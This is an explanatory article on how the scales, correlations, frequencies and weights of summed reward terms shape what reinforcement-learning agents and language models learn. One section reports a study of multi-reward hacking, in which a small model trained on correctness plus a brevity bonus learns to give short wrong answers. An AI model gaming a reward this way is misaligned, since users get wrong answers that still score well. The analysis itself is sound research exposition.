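# Weighted sums of rewards: how differences in scale decide what an agent learns

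## What a weighted sum of rewards is and what its weights mean

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and over many repetitions shifts towards the actions that bring in more reward. Engineers use this method to train game-playing programs and walking robots, and to tune language models. In most of these uses, the designer cares about more than one thing. For example, a delivery robot should be quick but should also avoid running into people. Designers commonly score each goal separately, multiply each score by a fixed number, called its weight, and add up the results. If the scores differ greatly in size, one of them can determine nearly everything the agent learns, and the weights then set its style of behaviour.

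### Policy, return, advantage, critic

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It can be as simple as "if someone is in the corridor, wait", but it is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. Training changes those probabilities.

The *return* is the reward added up over an episode, that is, over one run of the task. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

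G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + ...

where the subscripts number the time steps. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 37% of its face value.

The *advantage* of an action is how much higher its return is than the average return in the same situation. Suppose a robot meets a person in a corridor, and its return from that point averages 3. If pushing past yields 3.5, that action has an advantage of +0.5, and the policy update makes it more probable. If waiting yields 2.5, its advantage is −0.5, and the update makes it less probable. The advantage sets both the direction and the size of the update.

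Nobody knows the true average return for every situation, so many algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate it. Training alternates between improving the critic's predictions and moving the policy towards actions for which it predicts high returns.

### Why designers add rewards up

Write r₁, r₂, ... r_K for the separate scores, the *reward terms*, and w₁, w₂, ... w_K for the fixed numbers that multiply them, the *weights* (many papers call them coefficients). The total reward is the *weighted sum*

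R = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + ... + w_K·r_K

which the research literature calls linear scalarisation.

Designers do this because the standard algorithms maximise one number. Some researchers also think that one number is enough in principle. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) quotes the "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected total of a single received signal. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) describes the weighted sum as the typical way to build a reward in most applications.

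The sums can have many terms. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) splits the reward for Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which the agent lands a small spacecraft, into nine terms. One rewards a successful landing, one penalises a crash, and two penalise engine use. The other five encourage staying upright, slowing down, approaching the pad and touching it with each leg.

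The learning algorithm receives only the weighted total, not the separate terms. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) points out, crediting Skalse and Abate, that a problem with a weighted sum is always equivalent to an ordinary problem with one reward function, however many terms the sum has.

The pieces are still useful for bookkeeping, because addition passes straight through the definition of return. If G_k is the return that a policy collects on term k alone, then

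G = w₁·G₁ + w₂·G₂ + ... + w_K·G_K

and the same holds for expected returns and for advantages. MacGlashan and colleagues build on this: they train the critic to predict each term separately and apply the weights afterwards, so that they can re-score a policy under any set of weights without retraining the critic. The convenience holds only for a fixed policy. Under new weights a different policy may be best, and its returns on each term will be different too.

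Michailidis and colleagues object that summing rewards requires the designer to know the exact preferences before training, which they think is rarely the case. The alternative is to keep the rewards separate and learn a set of policies from which someone chooses later, but that set can grow exponentially with the number of objectives, which is probably part of why people still use sums. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to a paper that Sutton co-wrote, adds that summing is also limited mathematically, because there are good compromises between objectives that no choice of weights will favour.

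### The courier robot

Suppose a courier robot carries parcels around a building. Its reward has a delivery term, +1 for each parcel delivered, and a collision term, −1 for each collision. Training can arrive at either of two policies. The "fast" policy makes 10 deliveries and has 4 collisions an hour, while the "careful" policy makes 5 deliveries and has no collisions. The return is the hourly total, without discounting.

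With both weights at 1, the fast policy scores 10 − 4 = 6 and the careful one scores 5, so training favours the fast policy. Raising the collision weight to 2 lowers the fast policy's score to 10 − 8 = 2 and leaves the careful one's at 5, so the careful policy is now best. The two policies tie at a collision weight of 1.25.

The designer's choice of 2 sets an exchange rate between deliveries and collisions. The delivery weight is in points per delivery and the collision weight is in points per collision, so dividing the second by the first cancels the points and leaves 2 deliveries per collision. This means the designer accepts one more collision only if it brings more than two extra deliveries. The fast policy makes 5 extra deliveries for 4 more collisions, or 1.25 per collision, which is too few.

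In some applications, a weight is an actual price. The 2014 survey describes a case where one weight is the current price of pollution, which nobody knows during training. It then makes sense to prepare several policies and pick one when the price is known. The courier robot, like most agents in practice, is a simpler case because someone fixes its weights before training.

The rate is also constant. The fortieth collision of the hour lowers the total by as much as the first, and enough deliveries will offset any number of collisions. A designer who doesn't want a constant rate can make the collision term non-linear, for instance by squaring the number of collisions. MacGlashan and colleagues note that each term can be as non-linear as the designer likes, because only the final addition has to be linear.

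### Changing the units

Exchange rates depend on units, and this is where designers most easily go wrong. Suppose the robot's builders replace the collision counter with a force sensor, and every collision registers 200 newtons. The collision term is now −200 per collision instead of −1. To express the same preference as before, the weight must be 200 times smaller, so a weight of 1 per collision becomes 0.005 per newton. If the old weight of 1 stays in the code, the fast policy scores 10 − 800 = −790, and the robot learns to be careful because the sensor changed.

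| Delivery weight | Collision weight | Fast policy | Careful policy | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 per collision | 6 | 5 | fast |
| 1 | 2 per collision | 2 | 5 | careful |
| 10 | 20 per collision | 20 | 50 | careful |
| 1 | 1 per newton | −790 | 5 | careful |
| 1 | 0.005 per newton | 6 | 5 | fast |

The conversion is exact only because every collision here has the same force. If some collisions had a force of 50 newtons and others 400, measuring force instead of counting collisions would change what the designer is penalising, and no single conversion factor would make the two penalties equal.

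The conversion is easy to do in your head with two terms, but much harder with nine terms in nine different units. *MORAL* (2022), which presents a method that learns its weights from people's preferences, says that finding weights for rewards of highly different scales is a challenge for many algorithms.

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive constant multiplies every policy's score by that constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same, as the third row of the table shows. Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking. A sum of K terms has K − 1 independent ratios, so a sum of two terms has just one, the exchange rate.

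The rule holds when the constant multiplies every term in the sum, including any that the algorithm adds. Soft actor-critic, for example, gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices partly random, so that it does not settle on one behaviour too early. MacGlashan and colleagues, who adapt this algorithm, treat the bonus as another reward term. If the designer multiplies the delivery and collision weights by ten but leaves the bonus fixed, the bonus becomes a tenth as large relative to the other terms, and the best policy can change.

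Changing only one weight carries no such guarantee. *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2018) reports an extreme case, in which an agent received separate penalties for time, for accelerating forwards and for accelerating backwards. Three of the experiment's six sets of weights gave time a weight of zero. With those weights, the agent could learn to do nothing, since standing still incurred neither of the other penalties.

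### Importance and range

Decision analysis, the study of how to choose between options that differ on several counts, uses the same weighted sum, and its practitioners have long warned against reading each weight as the importance of its objective. Most people read weights this way, and many choose them this way. The 2014 survey, for example, states that each weight "quantifies the relative importance of the corresponding objective".

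Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, lists twelve common mistakes in setting trade-offs between objectives. A trade-off states how much one must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another, like the courier's exchange rate. Saying that safety is more important than speed does not specify a trade-off, because it gives no amounts.

The practical rule that follows is that an importance weight means nothing until someone states the range over which the attribute varies. A UK government guide, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, updated in May 2024, tells officials outright not to derive weights from importance alone. Its example is a family buying a car. Safety is obviously important, but if all the cars on the shortlist are about equally safe, safety does nothing to separate them and should get a low weight.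 (What counts is a term's effective weight, its share of the variation in the total, as opposed to the weight on paper.)

The guide recommends a procedure called swing weighting. The analyst first rescales each criterion so that the worst option scores 0 and the best 100. The group then picks the criterion whose step from worst to best matters most to them and gives it a weight of 100. A criterion whose step matters half as much gets 50, and so on.

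Suppose the courier's designer says that collisions matter twice as much as deliveries. If this means twice as much per unit, the collision weight is 2 and the careful policy wins. If it means that the whole range of collisions matters twice as much as the whole range of deliveries, the weight depends on those ranges. With only the careful and fast policies available, collisions run from 0 to 4 and deliveries from 5 to 10. Four collisions must then offset ten deliveries, twice the delivery range of 5, so the weight is 2.5 and the careful policy wins again. If a reckless policy with 10 deliveries and 40 collisions an hour is added, the designer's statement stays the same, but now forty collisions must offset ten deliveries. The weight falls to 0.25, and the fast policy beats the careful one by 9 to 5.

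Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, works through a case in which the error picks the wrong car. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and mileage, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, so price hardly differs. The usual rescaling nevertheless stretches that $200 gap to a full 0–10 scale, exactly as it stretches the larger differences in the other attributes. To correct for this, the analyst should multiply each weight by r/R, where r is the range among the options at hand and R is the range that the buyer had in mind when choosing the weight, and then rescale the weights to add up to 1. Monat gives the weights for no correction, partial correction and full correction, and the cars' scores follow from them:

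| Weights (price, mileage, performance, style) | Accord, $16,100 | Saturn, $16,000 | Cavalier, $15,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 (uncorrected) | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| 0.507, 0.132, 0.181, 0.181 (partly corrected) | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.179, 0.205, 0.308, 0.308 (fully corrected) | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

(Monat's text prints 0.3 for the uncorrected Accord, which must be a typo for 3.0.) Without the correction, the buyer chooses the Cavalier, whose only advantage over either rival is a trivially lower price. The middle row is more worrying, because the Cavalier stays narrowly ahead even after a substantial correction.

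People tend to correct their weights for range only partly. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) reports two experiments on three ways of asking people for weights. When people rated importance directly, they ignored the range. Swing weighting and explicit trade-off questions produced better weights, but both still fell short of the full correction. On the index in Monat's review of the literature, where 0 means no adjustment and 1 the right amount, Fischer's results are 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off questions. Two other studies average 0.34.

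Monat, who is promoting his own remedy, concedes that the shortfall often doesn't change the final choice. His remedy is to set the ends of each scale at what the buyer would consider terrible and excellent in general, regardless of the options available. If three televisions cost between $5,050 and $5,200 and the scale runs from $6,000 down to $4,000, their scores differ by less than one point out of ten, so the small price difference stays small. Fischer prefers scales fitted to the available options, because real differences can become too small to notice on a very wide scale. None of these experiments involved people designing rewards for an agent, but I would be surprised if engineers avoided the shortfall.

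Unlike a car buyer, a reward designer usually cannot list the options and see their ranges before choosing weights, because the policies do not exist until training produces them. The ranges also change during training. A courier robot that collides forty times an hour in its first week may vary only between zero and four collisions an hour by the end, while the weights in the code stay the same.

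## What makes one reward term dominate

Training works by comparing actions, so a reward term affects what an agent learns only if it differs between actions. A term can be enormous and still be the same for every action, which is why the common rule of thumb that the largest term in a weighted sum dominates is wrong as stated.

Suppose the courier robot's builders add a third term that gives 1,000 points for every hour on shift. With a collision weight of 2, the fast policy scores 1,002 and the careful one 1,005. The new term makes up more than 99% of each score, but the careful policy still scores 3 points higher. The term also cancels when the algorithm computes advantages, because an advantage is a return minus an average and both include the 1,000 points. *My FAULT* (2026), which penalises language-model agents for individual steps, derives the same result for its penalties: "a uniform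 penalty within a group cancels".

A reward term's influence is how much it varies between the choices, multiplied by its weight. Between the two policies, the delivery term differs by 1 × 5 = 5 points and the collision term by 2 × 4 = 8, so the collision term determines which policy gets the higher total reward.

### Each term's share of the variation

With more than two choices, the usual measure of variation is the standard deviation, or spread. Its square, the variance, is easier to divide among the terms. The division uses covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, and covariance passes through addition, so

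Var(R) = Cov(R, R) = Cov(w₁·r₁, R) + ... + Cov(w_K·r_K, R)

Dividing by Var(R) gives each term's share of the variation:

share of term k = Cov(w_k·r_k, R) / Var(R)

The shares always add up to 1. If the terms are independent, term k's share is w_k²·σ_k² divided by the sum of the same quantity over all terms, where σ_k is the spread of term k.

Suppose two independent reward terms have equal weights. Term A has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 1, while term B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. The variance of the total is 1² + 5² = 26, and B accounts for 25/26 of it, or 96%, although A is a hundred times larger on average. Multiplying A's weight by 5 would give the two terms equal shares of the variance. A designer who matched the means instead would cut A's weight to 0.01, which would lower its share from 4% to 0.0004%.

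This arithmetic applies to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models. GRPO samples several answers to one prompt, adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers and three rewards, in which the third reward's own variance makes up 91.1% of the variance of the total. When each reward's covariances with the others are also counted, the third reward's share is 93.3% and the other two have 3.3% each.

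Dividing by the standard deviation changes how strongly a group affects the policy, but not the ranking of answers within the group, because every answer's score is divided by the same number. If A were the only term, an answer one standard deviation above average on A would have an advantage of 1. With B in the sum, the same answer has an advantage of 1/√26, or about 0.2, if it is average on B.

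### Nominal and effective weights

In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) trace the share formula to two papers on test scoring by Stanley and Wang, from 1968 and 1970. The number the designer writes down is the nominal weight, and the share is the effective weight. In *Understanding Nominal and Effective Weights in School Accountability Systems* (2019), the Center for Assessment warns American states that the nominal weights in their school ratings often don't match each indicator's actual influence on the score.

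Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who averages scores for publications, teaching and administration with equal weights. The scores are independent, but publication scores have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1. Publications then account for 7/9 of the variation, or 78%, and teaching and administration for 1/9 each. (The preprint prints 1/63 for each of these two, but its own formula gives 1/9, and the three shares must add up to 1.)

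The dean can remove this imbalance by dividing each score by its spread. But if teaching and administration scores are correlated, they still count for more than publications. With a correlation of 0.7, each has an effective weight of 39%, while publications have only 23%. If the two scores were exact copies, they would act as one score counted twice and together account for 80% of the variation in the total, instead of the two thirds that equal weights suggest.

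Reward designers often create such correlations on purpose. Hu and colleagues train a code-writing model with seven reward terms, including 0.05 for valid syntax, 0.05 for compiling, 0.25 for running without errors, 0.60 for passing every test and up to 0.20 for speed. Each of these requires the one before it. Syntax has a weight of only 0.05, but a program with a syntax error scores at least 0.95 less on these terms than a program that passes every test. The designer may want a gap that large, but it doesn't appear in the list of weights.

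Strong correlations between terms can also make their weights almost irrelevant. The 2009 Human Development Index, which the United Nations used to rank countries, gave school enrolment a weight of 11% and income 33%. Its four indicators had pairwise correlations of 0.70 to 0.81, and Paruolo and colleagues find that all four were about equally influential.

Negative correlations can be worse. In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had the same nominal weight of 2/7, but holding the first fixed would have cut the index's variance by roughly two thirds, and holding the second fixed by less than a tenth. When Paruolo and colleagues tried to find weights that would give each component its intended importance, four of the five indices they tested needed some negative weights. If reward terms have similar correlations, a designer may be unable to get the intended balance with positive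 weights alone.

Effective weights can be negative. Suppose the courier robot tries the fast and careful policies equally often, with both weights at 1. The fast policy is 2.5 points above average on deliveries and 2 points below average on collisions, so its total is 0.5 points above average. The effective weights are then 500% for deliveries and −400% for collisions. If the collision weight is raised to 2, they become −167% for deliveries and 267% for collisions.

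Paruolo and colleagues object that a negative number can't be a share of the variance. They prefer to measure how much the variance would fall, on average, if one variable were fixed. Carlson (2014) argues more generally, in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, that a component's unique contribution is unambiguously defined only if the components are uncorrelated.

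For reward design, however, the sign is useful. A negative share means that the term favours the choices that the total disfavours, so the other terms outweigh it. The alternative measure would hide the conflict between the two courier terms. It would give both of them 100%, because either one is enough to tell which policy the robot used.

### Deciding the best policy and drowning out the signal

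The variation in a reward has two sources. Some of it comes from the agent's choices, and some comes from luck. A standard identity separates them:

Var(R) = Var(average R for each choice) + average of Var(R within each choice)

A reward term can affect which policy is best, through differences in its expected return between policies, and it can add noise that makes differences in expected return harder to detect. People use "dominate" for both effects, but a term can have one without the other.

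Suppose customers tip the courier robot at random, with a standard deviation of 30 points an hour however it drives. The careful policy still leads by 3 points an hour, but the robot has to learn this from experience. If it tries each policy for n hours, the standard error of the estimated gap is 30·√(2/n). Reducing this to 1.5 points, half the gap, takes 800 hours with each policy. If the tips had a standard deviation of 3 points instead, 8 hours with each would be enough.

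The same could be true of terms A and B. If B varies only by luck and A varies only with the agent's choices, A alone determines which policy is best, even though B accounts for 96% of the variation. With unlimited training, the agent would eventually favour the best policy, but a real training run may end before that happens.

Luck is less of a problem when a fixed rule scores a language model's answer, because the same answer always gets the same score. Scores then vary only between answers, and GRPO cannot learn without this variation. *MMR1* (2025) argues that prompts with higher reward variance guarantee a larger expected improvement under GRPO. But this improvement is in the total reward, which can rise because of a term that the designer considers minor.

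Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, show how this can happen even when two rewards have the same weight and the same range. In their model, a primary reward (such as correctness) and an auxiliary reward (such as brevity) are each 0 or 1. One action always earns the auxiliary reward and earns the primary one with probability η. Another action earns the primary reward with probability η + (1 − η)·ρ and the auxiliary one with probability η. If the rewards are simply added, the first action's expected total is higher by

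(1 − η)·(1 − ρ)

which is positive whenever both probabilities are below 1. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the brevity-seeking action averages 1.10 points and the correctness-seeking action 1.01. The two actions differ by 0.90 on brevity and by only 0.81 on correctness, because a short answer is guaranteed to be short but an attempt at a correct answer sometimes fails.

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update leads to the auxiliary action from any starting point. In one calculation, the policy starts with a 45% probability of the correctness-seeking action and a 5% probability of the brevity-seeking one. The correctness-seeking action becomes more likely at first, but the brevity-seeking action then replaces it.

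The proof covers a simplified model with three actions and no randomness in the updates. The experiments with real language models are more persuasive. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on correctness plus a bonus for answers under 200 tokens (word fragments). Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, it gave only a wrong answer, eight tokens long, with no working. The two rewards had the same range, so checking the ranges would not have revealed the problem.

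### Frequency and horizon

The number in the code is the size of a single payment, but the agent maximises the return, which also depends on how often the payments come and when. Suppose a walking robot earns 0.1 points for every step that it stays upright and 50 points for reaching a goal. If it reaches the goal on step 1,000, the two terms contribute as follows:

| Discount factor | 0.1 a step for 1,000 steps | 50 on the last step |
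|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 100 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 63.2 | 18.4 |
| 0.99 | 10.0 | 0.002 |

Without discounting, the small rewards add up to twice the large one. With a discount factor of 0.99, their total value at the start of the episode is about 4,600 times that of the large reward. These settings are realistic, since MacGlashan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 1,000 steps in their benchmark experiments.

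The balance also changes during the episode. The goal and the remaining upright steps are worth the same with about 180 steps to go, but with ten steps to go, the goal is worth 46 points and the remaining steps about 1.

As before, these totals matter only if the agent can change them. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps and the robot never falls, the upright bonus is constant and cancels out when we compare policies. But if reaching the goal ends the episode, the total bonus depends on when the robot gets there. Suppose it can reach the goal on step 100. Without discounting, it earns 10 + 50 = 60 points for reaching the goal and 100 points for standing until the time limit, so the best policy is to avoid the goal. With the same weights and a discount factor of 0.99, reaching the goal is worth 24.8 points and standing is worth 10.0, so the best policy is to reach the goal.

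Frequency affects noise as well. A consistent difference between two policies grows in proportion to the number of steps, while noise that is independent from step to step grows only with the square root. A difference of 0.01 a step becomes 10 points over 1,000 steps. Noise with a spread of 0.1 a step becomes only about 3.2 points. On a single step the noise is ten times larger than the difference, but over the whole episode it is about a third as large. A designer who wants to compare terms should therefore measure their spread over returns, not over single steps. (Return-based scaling, one of the methods for rescaling rewards, takes its name from this idea.)

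### Terms that the agent has mastered

A term's share usually shrinks as the agent gets better at what the term rewards. If a term is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent succeeds with probability p, the term's variance is p·(1 − p). This is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

*SEVA* (2026), which trains a language model to verify facts, reports that the model made format errors 28% of the time early in training. If a format term is 1 when the format is correct and 0 otherwise, its variance at that error rate is 0.20. If the reward also includes an independent correctness term with the same weight, on which the model succeeds half the time, the format term contributes 45% of the total reward's variance. Once format errors fall to 1%, its share is 4%. The format term may be the reason that format errors are rare, so the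 low share doesn't show that the term was useless.

A task that is too hard or too easy can make one reward term dominate. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) considers a weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a diversity reward. If the answers in a group are all correct or all incorrect, the accuracy reward is the same for each answer, so any variation in the total must come from the diversity reward, however small its weight.

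Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* that a model can nearly master a reward term on average and still vary a lot on it within particular groups. Suppose a model makes format errors in 3% of its answers and GRPO samples four answers to each prompt. If the errors are independent, about 11% of the groups contain at least one. The format term has no effect in the other 89%, but in those 11%, an answer with an error still has its reward lowered by the full format weight.

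### One critic output per term

An ordinary critic predicts only the total return, so its predictions don't show which reward term is responsible for a decision. MacGlashan and colleagues give the critic one output for each reward term, so it predicts each term's return separately.

SAC-D applies this to soft actor-critic. A simple version performed significantly worse than the original, which led to two changes. Soft actor-critic trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to avoid overestimating returns. Taking the lower estimate separately for each reward term makes the combined prediction too low, so the first change is to find the critic with the lower total and use all of its predictions.

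The second change, a method called CAGrad, stops large prediction errors on one term from overwhelming the training of the others. With both changes, the algorithm slightly outperformed the original across eight simulated control tasks, although its results varied more. Most of the slowdown comes from CAGrad. On one task, training ran at 174 steps a second with the original algorithm, 142 with SAC-D and 26 with SAC-D plus CAGrad.

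### The influence metric

MacGlashan and colleagues define a term's influence by removing it. In principle, this means finding the best policy with the term and the best policy without it, and measuring how far apart their actions are. Since that would require retraining the agent for every term, they compare a single small policy update instead:

I_k = λ·‖∇Q − ∇Q₋k‖

Here Q is the critic's predicted total return, Q₋k is the same prediction without term k, and λ is the size of the update. ∇ is the slope of the prediction as the action changes, and the double bars denote the length of the difference. A term's fractional influence is its influence divided by the sum of all the influences.

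Because Q is a weighted sum, removing term k takes away exactly w_k·Q_k. For a positive weight, the formula therefore simplifies to

I_k = λ·w_k·‖∇Q_k‖

A term's influence is its weight multiplied by how steeply its predicted return changes around the current action. This is a local version of weight times spread, and using predicted returns instead of individual rewards averages out most of the random variation.

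A reward term's size differs from its influence on the policy. For example, a reward might have three terms. The first peaks clearly at a particular action, but the second outweighs it. The second has high influence because the policy would move towards the first term's peak without it. The third adds a large value, but its influence is low because that value is nearly the same for every action.

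If there are only two terms, the simplified formula also gives each a fractional influence of 50% at any action where the total peaks, whatever their weights. The weighted slopes cancel out at a peak, so the two must be equal and opposite. The metric compares the sizes of these slopes and doesn't measure how close the agent ends up to the action each term favours.

### Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker

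In the nine-term Lunar Lander task, MacGlashan and colleagues tracked each term's average influence over ten training runs. The reward for landing had almost no influence at first, presumably because an untrained agent hardly ever lands. The crash penalty's influence started high and then declined, so the agent seems to have learned early to avoid crashing. The terms for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout. Designers add such terms to guide the agent towards the real goal, and the researchers suspect the agent relied on them too heavily. Several other terms never had much influence and might be unnecessary.

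The separate predictions also exposed a fault unrelated to the weights. Near the end of an episode, the predicted landing reward stayed flat while the actual return kept changing. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the reward, and nothing in the agent's observations showed how long it had been waiting. Adding this information to the critic's input raised the correlation between predicted and actual landing returns over the last 25 steps from 0.52 to 0.996.

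The penalty for falling in Bipedal Walker Hardcore is the clearest example of a dominant term. In this task, a two-legged robot has to cross rough ground, and the reward has terms for moving forward, falling, using the motors and keeping the head steady. Early in training, the penalty for falling influenced the agent far more than the reward for moving forward, and the agent often just stood still. A random policy is much more likely to fall over than to walk, so the agent encounters the penalty long before it discovers that walking increases its reward.

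To fix this, the researchers started the falling penalty at a weight of 0.01 and raised it towards 1 during training. Over ten runs, these agents made significantly more progress in the first 200,000 updates than agents with a constant weight. Standard training eventually produced good policies with the original weights, so those weights were not necessarily wrong, and the penalty dominated only because of what the agent had experienced so far.

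The reward term with the most influence on a trained agent can change from one moment to the next. During one episode, the forward term had the most influence except at two points. When the robot was in danger of falling into a pit, the falling penalty had the most influence until the robot regained its balance. The penalty also had the most influence when the robot got stuck, which suggests that the agent prefers standing still to falling when it can't move forward. Averaging each term's influence over the whole episode would have hidden both changes.

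MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. It applies only to the current policy and requires a reward that is a weighted sum. The influence metric also needs a critic that predicts returns for individual actions. These predictions are the agent's estimates and can be wrong. In Lunar Lander, for example, the critic sometimes predicted a positive return from the crash penalty, which can never be positive.

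*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) predicts how much of each term the agent will collect at each future step. This could help with the horizon problem, since the agent may collect reward from two terms at very different times even if their predicted returns are equal.

### Diagnostics for language models

GRPO has no critic, so the influence metric can't be used with it. But it scores several answers to the same prompt, so it is easy to compute a separate advantage for each term. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) does this for the parts of a longer task. It records how often an answer is above average on one part and below average on another, and how closely the weighted combination of these advantages matches the ordinary GRPO advantage. Frequent disagreement suggests a conflict that the total doesn't show.

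Besides the reward terms, a KL penalty and clipping often influence what a language model learns. The KL penalty discourages the model from moving too far from its original behaviour, and clipping limits how much one update can change the policy. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) divides each update into contributions from the reward, the KL penalty and clipping, and estimates how much each one promotes or suppresses individual tokens. It aims to find out why a model's summaries lose their emotional tone, which the reward alone might not explain.

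The most direct test of a term's influence is to remove it and train again. This is close to the original definition of influence that MacGlashan and colleagues found required too much computation to use. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to use software tools, then retrains it without each of its five reward terms in turn. Removing the tool-name term lowered the score on a test of multi-step tool use by 6.0 points. Removing the argument-quality term lowered the score on another benchmark by 4.2 points but raised the multi-step score, because the model went back to calling tools aggressively.

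*I2C-GRPO* (2026) reports a larger effect in a system that sorts alerts about cyberattacks. The system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.31 on both test sets without the term that rewards useful insights, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 without the bonus for asking questions. Removing the insight term left only bonuses for correct format and for asking questions, so the model was mainly rewarded for asking questions. According to the paper, this shows only that the system needs some term that distinguishes good steps from bad ones.

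Removal tests can also miss the influence of correlated terms. If two terms reward nearly the same behaviour, removing either one may change little, because the other still rewards it.

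## How behaviour changes as a weight is varied

Removing a reward term is the same as setting its weight to zero. More often, designers adjust a weight modestly and see how the agent's behaviour changes. A weight can grow tenfold with no visible effect, and then a change of 2% can replace the agent's whole style of behaviour.

### Switching points

With a delivery weight of 1 and a collision weight of w, each of the courier robot's policies scores

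deliveries − w·collisions

The fast policy scores 10 − 4w and the careful policy scores 5 whatever the weight, so they tie at w = 1.25. Below that weight the fast policy is best, so raising w from 0.1 to 1.2 doesn't change the robot's behaviour, and it still has 4 collisions an hour. Raising w from 1.24 to 1.26 makes the careful policy best, so the robot never collides but makes half as many deliveries.

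The highest achievable total reward barely changes when the behaviour does. It is 5.04 at w = 1.24 and 5 at w = 1.26. On a graph of this reward against w, the line slopes downwards until w = 1.25 and is flat after that. Its slope is minus the number of collisions under the best policy, so behaviour changes where the line bends.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* describes the general case. Each policy's score is a straight line in the weights, and the best available score is the upper edge of these lines. That edge is piecewise linear (made of straight segments) and convex, so its slope never decreases from left to right.

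If the designer raises one weight and leaves the others alone, the best policy's return on that term stays the same or goes up, while its returns on the other terms can rise or fall. So if the designer raises the collision weight and the robot collides more, either the measurement is noisy or at least one training run failed to find the best policy.

A real robot has more than two policies, so its behaviour can change gradually as the weight varies, though it doesn't have to. Suppose the courier can drive at any speed, and faster driving brings more collisions, from 0 to 4 an hour. If it makes 5 + 2.5·√c deliveries an hour when it has c collisions an hour, the weighted sum is highest at c = (1.25/w)². That is 4 collisions an hour at w = 0.625, 1 at w = 1.25 and 0.25 at w = 2.5, so the robot slows down gradually as the weight rises.

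Now suppose that a policy with c collisions makes 5 + 5·(c/4)² deliveries instead. The slowest and fastest speeds give the same results as before, and every speed in between is still available. But the best policy now jumps from 4 collisions to none at w = 1.25, just as it did with only two policies, because extra speed brings increasing returns rather than the diminishing returns of the previous example. A designer rarely knows in advance whether returns will increase or diminish.

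### Policies that no weight selects

Suppose the robot has a middle policy with 7 deliveries and 2.5 collisions an hour. It scores 7 − 2.5w, which beats the fast policy only if w is above 2 and the careful policy only if w is below 0.8. No weight satisfies both conditions, so training on the weighted sum will never favour the middle policy.

If the middle policy makes 9 deliveries instead, it is the best of the three for any w between 0.67 and 1.6:

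| Collision weight | Fast | Middle, 7 deliveries | Middle, 9 deliveries | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 5.75 | 7.75 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6.8 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 1.25 | 5 | 3.875 | 5.875 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The policy with 7 deliveries has fewer collisions than the fast policy and more deliveries than the careful one, so it isn't obviously bad. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is at least as good on every term and better on at least one. All three policies meet this definition. The set of Pareto-optimal policies is the Pareto front.

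On a graph with collisions on the horizontal axis and deliveries on the vertical axis, the careful policy is at (0, 5) and the fast policy is at (4, 10). The straight line between them passes through (2.5, 8.125). A middle policy is the best of the three for some weights if it lies above this line, but never if it lies below.

For any given weight, all outcomes with the same score lie on a straight line with slope w. Maximising the score means sliding that line upwards until it touches the last available outcome. Changing the weight tilts the line, but no tilt lets it reach an outcome that lies in a dent in the boundary. It can reach only outcomes on the outer edge of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the points.

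Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, describe this limit as well known and give a geometrical argument for it. Weighted sums find outcomes from every part of the Pareto front only if the front is convex. Das and Dennis minimise their objectives, so their convex front corresponds to one that bulges upwards in the courier's graph. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, raised the problem for reinforcement learning and published three test tasks with known fronts. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, still find that the usual ways of combining objectives into one score often approximate the front poorly.

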